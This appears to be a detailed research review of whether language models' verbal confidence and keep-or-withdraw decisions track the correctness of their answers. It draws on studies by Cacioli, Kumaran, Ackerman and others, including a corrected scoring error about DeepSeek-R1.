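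Some of them may have used a cruder strategy, such as adding randomness to their choices. Ackerman could test for this in models that return token probabilities, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that the alternatives he tested couldn't explain. This game is less direct evidence about errors, because the experimenter tells the model that its answer was wrong. It shows that a few models have some access to what they would answer, but not that they can detect whether that answer is right.

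### The result depends on the probe

Models that did better on the battery didn't tend to give more informative confidence scores on MMLU. For the 20 models that took both tests, Cacioli found a rank correlation of −0.07 between the battery correlations and the AUROCs for verbal confidence in the Atlas. With a separate sample of 500 MMLU questions, it was +0.07. If models had a general ability to recognise their errors, those that did well on one test should also have done well on the other.

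Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B all passed the battery, although their verbal confidence in the Atlas was close to useless. Gemini 3.1 Pro's withdrawals had no relationship with correctness, but Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.765 for its verbal confidence. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking also did well when they could give their confidence as a number. Haiku's withdrawal difference is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.70 and Opus's to 0.56, but Opus did better on verbal confidence, with an AUROC of 0.806 compared with Haiku's 0.767.

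The two abilities may still be related. With 20 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of −0.07 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.4, and the battery's measurements are noisy enough to hide a moderate relationship. The questions also differ. A puzzle about feps is very unlike an examination question on law, so a model could recognize its errors on one but not the other, whichever probe is used. To isolate the effect of the probe, Cacioli would have to ask for both a number and a keep-or-withdraw decision on the same questions.

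Ackerman ran a similar test. He asked the models that return token probabilities how confident they were of getting each question right, and compared their replies with their decisions in the Delegate Game on the same four question sets. In most cases, delegation decisions were more closely related to entropy than stated confidence was, and less closely related to surface cues. He also tried a simpler game with no teammate, in which models could either pass on a question or answer it, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. Passing depended more than delegating did on how hard the question would be for people in general. The questions were the same, so here the difference does come from the way of asking.

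*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from 30 conditions with open-weight models. Verbal confidence changed with the format of the request. Agreement among repeated answers had about twice the resolution of verbal confidence, meaning that accuracy differed more between confidence levels, but it took about ten times as much computation. Cacioli recommends that anyone who reports a missing signal name the probe and the task. That seems right on this evidence, and it applies equally to anyone who reports finding a signal.

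### Is withdrawing an answer just a habit?

A model's developers may have trained it to stand by its answers or to back down when questioned, so the keep-or-withdraw probe might measure the effects of that training. Cacioli concedes that the probe may capture response style as much as monitoring.

There is good evidence that such habits exist. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open-weight models give up points to consult an expert. At the largest deduction, a right answer from the expert earned fewer points than a wrong answer of the model's own, so no degree of doubt could justify asking. The models still asked between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time. In the Delegate Game, some models hardly ever delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering.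 *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same games, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned heavily away from answering. The same tendencies appeared without a teammate, so misjudging the teammate is an unlikely cause. Prompt wording could also matter, so Kumaran ran a commit-or-abstain experiment with and without cautionary language.

A user needs a model's decision to keep or withdraw an answer to help show whether the answer is correct. A uniform habit doesn't help, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers and leaves the difference between their withdrawal rates at zero. Such a habit can explain why Opus keeps so many answers and Haiku so few, but not why both withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones.

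*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the reply some support. The experiment measured how four models distributed probability over the answer options, first when they could not abstain and then when they could. The distribution stayed fairly stable between the two phases when a model went on to answer, but shifted more when it abstained. A fixed tendency to abstain would have left the relative probabilities of the answer options unchanged.

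I think the reply answers the claim that withdrawals are only a habit. It is a weaker defence of comparing models by their withdrawal differences, because a habit can shrink a real difference. Suppose a model withdraws answers that fall below a criterion, as in Koriat and Goldsmith's account, and that its estimates for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, as in the standard signal detection model. We can then calculate the distance between Opus's curves from its two withdrawal rates. If Opus raised its criterion until it withdrew 19% of its right answers, as Haiku does, it would withdraw about 50% of its wrong ones. Its withdrawal difference would rise from 0.12 to 0.31 without any improvement in its estimates. Haiku's 0.40 would still be higher, but with only 28 errors from Opus, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

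Habits that depend on the question can also create a difference in withdrawal rates between right and wrong answers. A model trained to be cautious about medicine will withdraw more medical answers, and if it makes more mistakes in medicine, its withdrawals will track correctness even if it never assesses the particular answer. Ackerman's controls remove some of these effects, but Cacioli's correlations for the battery have no such controls. A signal based on subject matter may still be useful to a user, but it can't separate a right medical answer from a wrong one, and it will fail on any new set of questions where the cautious subjects aren't the difficult ones.

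## Does the report reflect correctness or something else?

A model's verbal confidence partly predicts whether its answer is correct, but it better predicts whether the model will later keep that answer. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, measured both relationships on the same answers. Given his results, a user who reads "90%" as the chance that an answer is correct may mostly be learning that the model is unlikely to change it.

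### Answer, rate, then commit or abstain

The experiment has three steps. First, the model answers a question. Second, in a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, choosing one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Non-reasoning models also give a number from 0 to 100. These two steps don't mention abstaining.

In the last step, a keep-or-withdraw probe, the model sees the question and its answer again, but not its rating. It can commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which replaces the answer with "I don't know". The probe's standard wording urges caution and warns that some questions have no correct option.

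Kumaran calculates two AUROCs from the same ratings. One is the usual AUROC for correctness. The other is the probability that a random answer the model committed to had a higher rating than a random answer it abstained on. He then takes the difference:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The non-reasoning models were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B with its thinking mode off. They answered four-option factual questions, which Kumaran had adapted from SimpleQA, and ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Across the eight pairs of model and test, the AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for log-probability confidence, but only from 0.53 to 0.65 for the ten-label ratings.

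For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the 0–100 ratings and the log-probabilities both predicted the model's decisions with an AUROC of 0.84. For correctness, the ratings had an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with 0.74 for the log-probabilities. The gap between the AUROCs for decisions and correctness is therefore about 0.24 for the ratings and 0.10 for the log-probabilities. Over all eight pairs, the median gap was +0.13 for the ten-label ratings and +0.02 for the log-probabilities.

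The cautious wording doesn't explain the gap. When Kumaran removed it, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap for the ten-label ratings still exceeded 0.05 in seven of the eight pairs.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Cacioli's finding that models' scores on his keep-or-withdraw battery were unrelated to their AUROCs for verbal confidence. Cacioli compared different models and used different questions for the two probes, whereas Kumaran compared the answers one model gave to one set of questions. When a model rates its answer to a question highly, it also tends to keep that answer, even if it is wrong. Asking for both therefore gives a user less independent evidence than it seems to.

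### The gap in reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with thinking on. He added two harder tests, the difficult tier of SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions, mostly with ten options) and Humanity's Last Exam, where the models wrote their own answers. Each model had its reasoning trace available both when it rated its answer and when it decided whether to commit to it.

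The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 model-test pairs, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam (−0.08), where its ratings were nearly all the same. The gaps did not differ significantly in size from those of the non-reasoning models (p = 0.83). That doesn't show that reasoning training leaves the gap unchanged, because most of the models and half of the tests differed between the two groups.

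The ratings still contained information about correctness. Their AUROC for correctness was above 0.5 in all 16 pairs, ranging from 0.54 for Qwen on SimpleQA to 0.78 for GPT-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro. In every pair, the models also abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. The non-reasoning models did the same in all eight of their pairs, by 3 to 22 points. Some of these differences, such as Kimi K2's five points on SimpleQA, are small enough to be chance on their own, but chance is very unlikely to explain why all 24 are positive.

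GPT-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro had the highest AUROC for correctness and the largest difference in abstention between wrong answers (29%) and right ones (3%). Even here, the confidence ratings predicted whether the model would abstain (AUROC 0.96) much better than whether its answer was correct.

### Qwen 3 235B with thinking on and off

Qwen 3 235B is the only model that Kumaran ran both with and without a written reasoning trace. He prompted it either to give only an option or to think step by step. The comparison therefore tests the effect of writing a trace, not of reasoning training. The table combines figures that Kumaran reports separately. Its AUROCs are for correctness, and its gaps are for the ten-label ratings.

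| Test | Thinking | Accuracy | AUROC, verbal confidence | AUROC, log-probability | Abstained when wrong | Abstained when right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Off | 65% | 0.557 | 0.734 | 13% | 7% | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | On | 81% | 0.535 | 0.561 | 13% | 8% | +0.16 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 43% | 0.645 | 0.714 | 41% | 18% | +0.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 87% | 0.692 | 0.544 | 18% | 3% | +0.18 |

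Thinking doubled Qwen's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and reduced the calibration error of its ratings from 0.311 to 0.052. Discrimination hardly changed. The AUROC for verbal confidence rose by 0.047 on MMLU-Pro and fell by 0.022 on SimpleQA, and both changes are within sampling error. With thinking on, Qwen made only about 64 errors on MMLU-Pro, so that AUROC is uncertain by roughly ±0.06. Calibration probably improved mainly because accuracy rose towards ratings that had been far too high.

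On MMLU-Pro, the withdrawal difference fell from 0.22 to 0.15 with thinking on, but Qwen also committed to its answers much more often, which can shrink the difference by itself. If we again assume that its estimates for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves rose from about 0.67 to 1.02 standard deviations. The 1.02 depends on about 11 errors that Qwen abstained on, so the rise could be chance, but there is no sign that thinking made its decisions less informative.

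Log-probabilities lost most of their value for predicting correctness when Qwen was thinking. By the end of a trace, the model has usually settled on an answer, and the probability of that answer can be close to 1 whether it is right or wrong. With thinking on, Qwen's verbal confidence predicted correctness on MMLU-Pro better than log-probability did (0.69 compared with 0.54). Across the reasoning models, verbal confidence did better in four of the seven pairs where Kumaran could measure both. Log-probabilities read at the answer are therefore a poor standard for judging a reasoning model's reported confidence.

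The gap was larger with thinking on in both tests. Qwen's traces may account for some of this, because Qwen reread the same trace before rating its answer and before deciding whether to abstain. A persuasive argument in the trace for a wrong answer would push the rating and the decision in the same direction. On MMLU-Pro, the intervals for the two gaps also overlap, and Qwen abstained only about 23 times with thinking on.

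### One noisy estimate or two signals?

A positive gap could arise even if confidence were only an estimate of correctness. Kumaran describes two accounts that would each produce such a gap. In the first, the model has a single internal estimate of whether its answer is right. Its rating is a noisy reading of that estimate, and the model abstains when the reading falls below a threshold. In the second, the rating also includes an inclination to commit that is unrelated to correctness.

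The first account would explain a gap. If a model abstained whenever its rating was below 70%, the ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, even if they predicted correctness badly.

To tell the accounts apart, Kumaran uses log-probability as a stand-in for the internal estimate. For each non-reasoning model and test, he fits a straight line that predicts the rating from the log-probability confidence, then keeps the residual, which is how far the rating falls above or below that line. Log-probability explained 2% to 16% of the variation in the ten-label ratings, so the residuals contain most of that variation.

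The residuals predicted abstention in all eight pairs (median AUROC 0.64), but they didn't predict correctness (median 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed verbal confidence from log-probability, what remained predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). He argues that under the first account the residual ratings would be noise and predict neither outcome, so the results favour the second.

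That argument has a weakness, because noise can predict abstention too. Suppose two answers have the same log-probability, and noise moves one rating to 60% and the other to 90%. With a threshold of 70%, the model abstains on the first answer and commits to the second. The residual is only noise, but it predicts both decisions. It would fail to predict them only if the noise changed each time the model assessed an answer.

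In Kumaran's experiment, the model didn't see its rating when it made its decision, so random slips in the rating can't explain the link. But a consistent mistake could. For example, a familiar name might make a wrong answer look right both when the model rates it and when it decides whether to commit. The model would then be using one poor estimate of correctness for both, with no separate inclination to commit.

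Kumaran also points out that some residuals were inversely related to correctness, with AUROCs as low as 0.40. He argues that if the residuals were extra evidence of correctness that log-probability had missed, they should have been positively related to correctness. But the subtraction can cause this reversal by itself when the ratings barely vary, because subtracting a multiple of the log-probability then leaves little except the log-probability with its sign reversed.

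This happened in one of Kumaran's own results. On MMLU-Pro, 98.6% of Gemma 4's numeric ratings were exactly 100, and the ratings had an AUROC of 0.504 for correctness. The subtraction lowered that to 0.215, close to the 0.20 that would come from reversing log-probability, which had an AUROC of 0.80. Kumaran sets this case aside because the ratings barely vary, but the same effect probably lowers the other figures wherever ratings bunch together. It can't explain why the residuals predicted abstention, since it would lower those AUROCs too.

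In a second analysis, which doesn't depend on the subtraction, Kumaran used the ratings and log-probabilities together to predict correctness and calculated how much of the explained variation each accounted for on its own. Log-probability accounted for 42% to 87%. The verbal ratings typically added about 2%, although the ten-label ratings added 11% to 13% for two models on MMLU-Pro. When the analysis predicted abstention instead, the more informative of the two verbal ratings alone accounted for 16% to 64%.

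Together, the two analyses make it unlikely that the distinctive part of verbal confidence is mostly further evidence of correctness. They don't rule out a single estimate that is wrong in consistent ways. Log-probability is also an imperfect proxy for whatever evidence the model has, so removing it may leave some of that evidence behind. In reasoning models, it is such a weak proxy that we can learn little from the test. Removing both log-probability and actual correctness left a median of 87% of the ratings' power to predict abstention, but we'd expect that if the log-probabilities contained little evidence to remove.

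Much of the variation in a model's verbal confidence is unrelated to whether its answer is right, but the model still acts on that confidence. Both accounts have to explain this result, which matters more to a user than the difference between the two accounts.

### Inside Gemma 4

Kumaran also looked for this pattern in Gemma 4's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a token. For 2,000 SimpleQA questions, he recorded the activations just after the answer, before any prompt about abstaining. He then trained two linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. One predicted whether the answer was right, and the other predicted whether the model would later abstain.

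The decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 higher than the model's three confidence measures combined. The correctness probe reached only 0.66. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, so an answer's position along one barely predicted its position along the other. The decision probe reached only 0.68 at the last word of the question, so most of the information about the decision appeared once there was an answer to assess. In Gemma 3, the probes reached 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

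We should expect some of this difference whichever account is right. The same network produces the decision from nearly the same text, whereas correctness depends on facts that the network may have wrong. For example, we wouldn't expect a model that has learned a false date to represent it as false. The behavioural results for log-probability are harder to explain this way. Log-probability also comes from the network, yet in non-reasoning models it predicts correctness about as well as it predicts decisions.

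To test for a causal effect, Kumaran used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. He computed the direction by subtracting the average activations for the 100 lowest-rated answers from the average for the 100 highest-rated. He removed the part that overlapped with a similar direction for log-probability, then steered Gemma 4 with the remainder as it chose whether to commit or abstain on 200 other questions.

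Pushing the activations towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Pushing them towards high confidence made it abstain less often, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. Steering with the part specific to log-probability also changed how often it abstained, so the decision appears to depend on both signals.

This evidence comes from one model on one test. Kumaran compared steered runs with unsteered ones, not with runs steered in random directions, so some of the effect might come from disturbing the network. But disturbance alone would not explain why steering in opposite directions had opposite effects. In Gemma 3, the directions for verbal confidence and log-probability were too similar to separate, so he couldn't run the same test there.

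### Do models judge the question or themselves?

A model's confidence may instead reflect how hard a question looks for models in general, rather than what that particular model knows. Moran and Whiting (2026) argue this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They define individuated metacognition as the ability to assess one's own chances on a particular question, without attempting it, using more than a sense of difficulty that all models share.

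Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. In the main version, the model gave a brief explanation and a yes or no before attempting the question. They separately tested whether the model could answer it.

Moran and Whiting's main measure compares models in pairs. Suppose model A reports that it can answer a question and model B reports that it can't. If these reports reflect the models' abilities, A should tend to get the question right and B wrong. Moran and Whiting calculate a correlation, Kendall's τ, between the differences in confidence and the differences in performance. It is zero if knowing which model is more confident doesn't help predict which will do better.

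The average correlation was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions from SQuAD, answered without the accompanying passages, and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even these small values may have little to do with self-knowledge. If the stronger model in a pair answers yes more often, the pair will show a positive correlation even when neither model's reports track which particular questions it can answer. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition problems where the average was 0.072.

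To explain the exception, they divided the models into two groups by training. The reasoning group included DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.2 and recent Claude and Gemini models, and the other group included GPT-4o and Llama 3. On MATH, the correlation appeared mainly in pairs with one model from each group, where the median was 0.129. Pairs from the same group showed no significant correlation.

When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it in their explanation and then said yes or no. Moran and Whiting treat this as a confound, because a model that tries the problem first is using its ability in order to judge it. That follows from their definition, but how the model found out doesn't matter to a user who wants to know whether an answer is right. Finding no signal between two reasoning models is also weak evidence against self-knowledge, since two strong models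 may disagree on too few of these problems to reveal one.

The best evidence for a shared sense of difficulty comes from comparing one model's answers with those of all the models. Moran and Whiting chose a representative model for each benchmark, and two for SQuAD, and asked it the same yes-or-no question 20 times. They compared its share of yes answers with the average of one answer from each model. The average predicted the chosen model's successes better than its own share did in six of seven cases, and the seventh was nearly a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 using the average and 0.622 using its own answers.

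Taken together, the models' confidence reports were good at identifying questions that nearly every model gets right or wrong. On SQuAD, the models' shared ranking of questions by confidence had a correlation of 0.59 with their shared ranking by performance. Leaving out these questions reduced it to 0.23. Some fall is inevitable, because removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves less variation to explain. But on MATH, the correlation barely fell, from 0.36 to 0.34, when the models had solved a problem with the help of a worked solution and then had to say whether they could have done so without it.

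Confidence based on how hard a question is for models in general can still help someone who uses a single model. If models tend to fail on the same questions, this confidence will be lower on that model's errors, and its AUROC will be above 0.5. It won't help much with choosing between models, so a system that sends each question to the model reporting the highest confidence would gain little from those reports.

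The study has other limits. A yes-or-no answer can't show that a model is slightly less sure of one question than another, and two models that both answer yes count as equally confident. Moran and Whiting classified models as reasoning or non-reasoning using public descriptions of their training. They also had no verified labels for when a model was solving a problem in its explanation, so they used a rule based on features such as mathematical notation and numbered steps.

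More importantly, the main version asks for a forecast before there is an answer to assess. Kumaran's probes suggest that this matters, since information about Gemma 4's decision was much weaker before the model had an answer. He also measured the difficulty of the SimpleQA questions by how often GPT-4o got them right in 20 attempts. After he controlled for correctness and log-probability, the ten-label ratings kept 17% to 92% of their power to predict abstention, depending on the model. Controlling for difficulty as well changed those shares by less than two percentage points. Difficulty for GPT-4o therefore explains little of the remaining link between the ratings and abstention, although it may not capture how hard a question looks.

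### Uncertainty signals in Llama models

Two studies of Meta's Llama models found that confidence reports draw on the model's own uncertainty. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* found directions in the activations that varied with how evenly the model spread its probability over the options in factual multiple-choice questions. The same directions were informative about its uncertainty on other datasets and when it stated its confidence or decided whether to delegate a question. Steering the model along them changed how often it delegated.

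Removing the directions had weaker and more selective effects. The study concludes that the directions are enough to influence delegation, but that delegation also depends on other things. This fits Kumaran's finding that Gemma 4's decisions responded to both a direction specific to log-probability and one specific to verbal confidence.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* examined how training affects this link in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. It compared the model's stated confidence with its uncertainty over the answer options when the model answered the same question separately. The two were already related before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and were more strongly related afterwards.

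Further training on the Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, also brought the model's stated confidence closer to its uncertainty. The only training labels were "answer" and "delegate", so the model had no examples of confidence ratings to copy. Altering the relevant activations changed its confidence reports but left its accuracy largely unchanged.

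Steering changed the model's decision while the question stayed the same, which is hard to explain if the model only reads difficulty from the question's wording. But a model's internal uncertainty could be higher on questions that all models find hard. Reports based on that uncertainty would then look like the shared signal that Moran and Whiting describe. To show that the reports are specific to a model, researchers would need to test whether its reports follow its own uncertainty more closely than another model's on the same questions.

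A model's confidence reports can accurately reflect its own uncertainty without tracking whether its answers are correct. If a model has learned something false, it may put nearly all its probability on the wrong option, and an accurate report of its uncertainty would then express high confidence in a wrong answer.

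## Did reasoning training flatten or invert the signal in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen?

There is no good evidence that reasoning training inverted DeepSeek-R1's confidence. The best-known claim that it did came from a scoring error. In a keep-or-withdraw probe, R1 withdraws nearly every answer, right or wrong, so its decisions are useless as a filter. Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking keeps nearly every answer. Its signal looks close to flat, but it made so few errors that the result is uncertain. Both models did much better when they could state their confidence as a number.

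### The claim of April 2026

The claim comes from *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested 20 models on questions with keep-or-withdraw probes. The paper reported that R1 tended to withdraw its right answers and keep its wrong ones. The correlation between keeping an answer and being right was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the model kept every wrong answer and withdrew every right one. The withdrawal difference was −0.868. The paper also reported that Qwen Thinking kept 97% of its errors.

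Cacioli compared each of these reasoning models with a related model, R1 with DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen Thinking with Qwen Instruct. He wrote that the pairs isolated the effect of chain-of-thought training, and concluded that this training distorts confidence in opposite directions depending on how developers implement it.

An inversion that strong would have made R1's confidence dangerous to rely on. In the first version of *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli reported that R1 was 85% accurate overall but only 11% accurate on the tenth of questions where it was most confident. Cacioli withdrew that claim and the inversion in November, and now finds that R1's accuracy stays near 98% at every level of confidence.

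In his original paper on the battery, also from April, Cacioli had instead classed R1 as a case of blanket withdrawal, pointing out that it answered correctly and then took the answer back. That reading is much closer to what the corrected data support.

### How declined questions became confident errors

The error arose in the battery's sixth track, where a model could answer a question, ask for a hint or decline. R1 declined 71 of the 72 questions. Declining left no answer to keep or withdraw, but the test software recorded KEEP and BET by default. The grading then counted each missing answer as wrong, so the analysis treated the questions R1 declined as errors made with the highest confidence.

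The default affected other models too. Across all 20 models, Cacioli found 142 non-answers, 139 of them marked KEEP and BET. R1 produced half of the 142, so the default affected it more than any other model.

The table separates R1's real answers from the questions it declined. It leaves out the one question in the sixth track that R1 didn't decline.

| | Kept | Withdrawn | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
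| Right answers | 24 | 422 | 94.6% |
| Real errors | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| Declined questions, logged as KEEP and BET | 71 | 0 | 0% |
| "Errors" as counted in April (real errors plus declined questions) | 71 | 6 | 7.8% |

These counts are enough to rebuild the April figure. The following is arithmetic from the corrected counts, not a calculation that Cacioli sets out:

withdrawal rate on counted errors = 6 / 77 = 7.8%

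withdrawal rate on right answers = 422 / 446 = 94.6%

withdrawal difference = 7.8% − 94.6% = −86.8 percentage points, or −0.868

These counts also reproduce two other figures in the April paper. The correlation calculated from them is −0.798, exactly as reported. In that paper, R1 bet on 98.7% of its errors. R1 bet on five of its six real errors, and adding the 71 default bets to both numbers gives 76 out of 77, or 98.7%.

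Three figures match to the last digit, which leaves little doubt that the inversion came from counting unanswered questions as wrong answers. All 71 of the "wrong answers" that R1 supposedly kept were questions it had declined to answer, so it kept no real errors.

A second mistake made R1's results look even stranger. In April, Cacioli reported that R1 bet on all 77 answers it kept and all 171 it withdrew. That is 248 answers, but the battery had 524 questions. In the corrected counts for the five tracks with fixed keys, R1 declined to bet on 275 of its 452 answers. The April table had evidently dropped the responses without a bet, and 71 of its 77 kept answers were declined questions.

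### Unusable, but not shown to be inverted

R1 correctly answered 446 of the 452 questions with fixed answer keys. It withdrew all six wrong answers and 94.6% of the right ones (95% interval 92.1% to 96.4%), which left 24 correct answers.

A user who relied only on those 24 answers would avoid all six errors but lose 422 correct answers. R1 is the only one of the 20 models to fail Cacioli's validity screen outright on this probe, and it fails because it withdraws so many correct answers.

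The fact that R1 withdrew all six errors is almost no evidence that it recognised them as errors. If it had withdrawn each answer with the same 94.6% probability, whether or not the answer was correct, it would still have withdrawn all six about 72% of the time.

Six errors also can't rule out a weaker inversion. Cacioli doesn't report a withdrawal difference for R1, because his rules require at least ten errors. The interval formula he uses for the other models would give R1 a range of roughly −0.34 to +0.08. R1 could therefore keep its errors somewhat more often than its right answers, but an inversion of −0.868 is far outside the range. The upper end is low because R1 already withdraws so many right answers that it couldn't withdraw wrong ones much more often.

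In the corrected data, only R1's bets suggest more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. R1 bet on five of its six errors (83%) but only 39% of its right answers. Cacioli combined the bets with the keep-or-withdraw decisions into four levels of confidence, which gave an AUROC of 0.319, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.50.

The difference in betting is only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). If R1 had declined one of those five bets, the p-value would have been about 0.2. All six errors also come from the metacognition track. If R1 bets more often in that track, whether it is right or wrong, it would appear in the pooled data to bet more often on its errors. Settling this would require giving R1 harder questions of the same kind, so that it made enough errors to compare its bets on right and wrong answers within one track.

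### Was R1 just being cautious?

In the April battery paper, Cacioli proposed that long reasoning raises so much uncertainty in R1 that the model withdraws answers indiscriminately. He noted that this couldn't be a general effect of chain-of-thought reasoning, since Qwen Thinking keeps nearly all its answers.

The declined questions fit this explanation. In Cacioli's sample question for the sixth track, the task is to give the chemical formula of water. Declining earned only a quarter of the credit, so a model that declines nearly every question in such a track gives up points it could easily win.

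Caution alone can't explain R1's bets. R1 withdrew 428 answers but bet that 171 of them, or 40%, were correct. Doubting an answer is a reason both to withdraw it and not to bet on it. In April, Cacioli reported that no other model both withdrew an answer and bet on it for more than 0.6% of questions. Cacioli has corrected this too. Gemma 3 1B did so on 17% of its right answers and GPT-5.4 nano on 3%, both far below R1's 37%.

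R1's numerical confidence doesn't suggest a generally cautious model either. On MMLU, R1 passed Cacioli's screen with the cut-off at 90, which requires a confidence of at least 90 on more than half of a model's right answers. The battery uses different questions, but R1 got 98.7% of its keyed questions right, compared with 91.5% of the MMLU questions, so it doesn't seem to have had more reason for doubt on the battery.

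R1 may instead have interpreted WITHDRAW as something other than "this answer is probably wrong". In Cacioli's sample questions the probe is just "KEEP or WITHDRAW?", with no explanation of what happens to a withdrawn answer. This is also a guess, but it would be easy to test by rewording the probe, swapping the order of the options or attaching a payoff to each.

Reading R1's reasoning traces would also help, since they should show some doubt if the model withdraws answers because it is unsure. But the published data for the keyed tracks don't include the traces, and Cacioli warns that the harness may have filled in other values by default.

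There are two reasons to take that warning seriously for R1. The first is an extraction error in the Atlas. Cacioli's software took each confidence score from the first "Confidence:" in the output, which for R1 included its reasoning. On 82 questions, the extracted score differed from the one in R1's final answer. If the battery's software searched R1's output in a similar way, it could have recorded a WITHDRAW that appeared only in R1's reasoning.

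The second is R1's accuracy on the battery. It got all 362 questions right in four of the five tracks and made six errors overall, compared with 28 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MMLU, R1 made more errors than Opus, 127 to 74. R1 may be that good at two-choice puzzles, because it reasons at length before answering. But someone should also check this near-perfect score against the responses.

### Each reasoning model beside its relative

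The table gives the corrected results for both pairs on the 452 questions.

| Model | Errors | Errors kept | Right answers withdrawn | Withdrawal difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51 | 42 (82%) | 6.7% | +0.109 | 0.023 to 0.237 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 0 | 94.6% | too few errors | – |
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 45 | 33 (73%) | 5.2% | +0.215 | 0.105 to 0.360 |
| Qwen 80B Thinking | 27 | 26 (96%) | 0.7% | +0.030 | −0.003 to 0.176 |

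The two DeepSeek models differed most in how often they withdrew right answers, which was 6.7% of the time for V3.2 and 94.6% for R1. V3.2 bet on 14 of its 51 errors and R1 on five of its six. But the comparison can't show that R1 lost an ability V3.2 has, because we don't know how well R1's withdrawals track its errors, and V3.2's track them only weakly. When Cacioli redrew random halves of the questions, his screen classified V3.2 the same way only 49% of the time.

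The Qwen pair is better evidence of a flattened signal. Instruct withdrew 12 of its 45 errors, while Thinking withdrew one of its 27. If both models withdrew errors at the same underlying rate, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Instruct withdrew wrong answers measurably more often than right ones. Thinking showed no measurable difference, but 27 errors are too few for Cacioli to establish that it has blanket confidence. The Qwen models are also a closer match than V3.2 and R1 because they share a base model.

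Even so, Thinking may simply withdraw answers less readily, without having become worse at recognising its errors. It withdrew only three of its 425 right answers. If we again assume two bell curves of equal width, the withdrawal rates imply that the curves are about 1.0 standard deviations apart for Instruct and 0.67 for Thinking.

The apparent decline depends on a single withdrawn error. If Thinking had withdrawn two errors, its curves would also have been 1.0 apart. The data are therefore equally compatible with a real loss of information and with a stricter criterion for withdrawing answers. Kumaran saw a similar shift in Qwen 3 235B, which also kept more of its answers with thinking on.

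The cause makes no difference to someone who uses the withdrawals as they are. Discarding the answers Instruct withdrew would remove 12 errors and raise its accuracy from 90.0% to 92.1%. Doing the same for Thinking would remove one error and raise its accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. Thinking is still more accurate after filtering, but almost none of that accuracy comes from its withdrawals.

### The same four models with a confidence score

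The Atlas includes all four models and recorded a confidence from 0 to 100 with each MMLU answer. The reasoning model had the highest AUROC in both families, R1 among the three DeepSeek models and Qwen Thinking among the four Qwen models.

| Model | Questions scored | Errors | Accuracy | AUROC, verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,371 | 135 | 90.2% | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,500 | 127 | 91.5% | 0.769 |
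| Qwen 80B Instruct | 1,498 | 215 | 85.6% | 0.637 |
| Qwen 80B Thinking | 1,500 | 104 | 93.1% | 0.745 |

These figures are based on many more errors than the battery's, and R1's AUROC was well above chance. On the separate sample of 500 MMLU questions, it was 0.806. Replacing the numbers that Cacioli's software took from the wrong part of R1's output with R1's final scores lowers its Atlas AUROC only to 0.766. Whatever explains its withdrawals, R1 can still give informative confidence reports after reasoning training.

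R1's lead over V3.2 is only 0.035, however. A rough calculation from the numbers of errors puts the standard error of that difference at about 0.036, so R1 may be no better than V3.2. The Qwen difference of 0.108 is about three times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

R1's advantage over V3.2 also varied by subject. R1 had a higher AUROC in applied subjects, the humanities and social questions, but a lower one in factual recall, formal reasoning and natural science. Qwen Thinking had a higher AUROC than Instruct in five of the six groups and nearly the same one in the humanities. We can't conclude much about where each model improved because the AUROCs for single groups are too imprecise, but Qwen's gain doesn't depend on one kind of question.

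### Fewer confident errors or more doubt?

To find out why R1's AUROC was higher than V3.2's, Cacioli compared the two models' answers to the same 1,371 questions. V3.2 gave 135 wrong answers, each with a confidence of at least 70.

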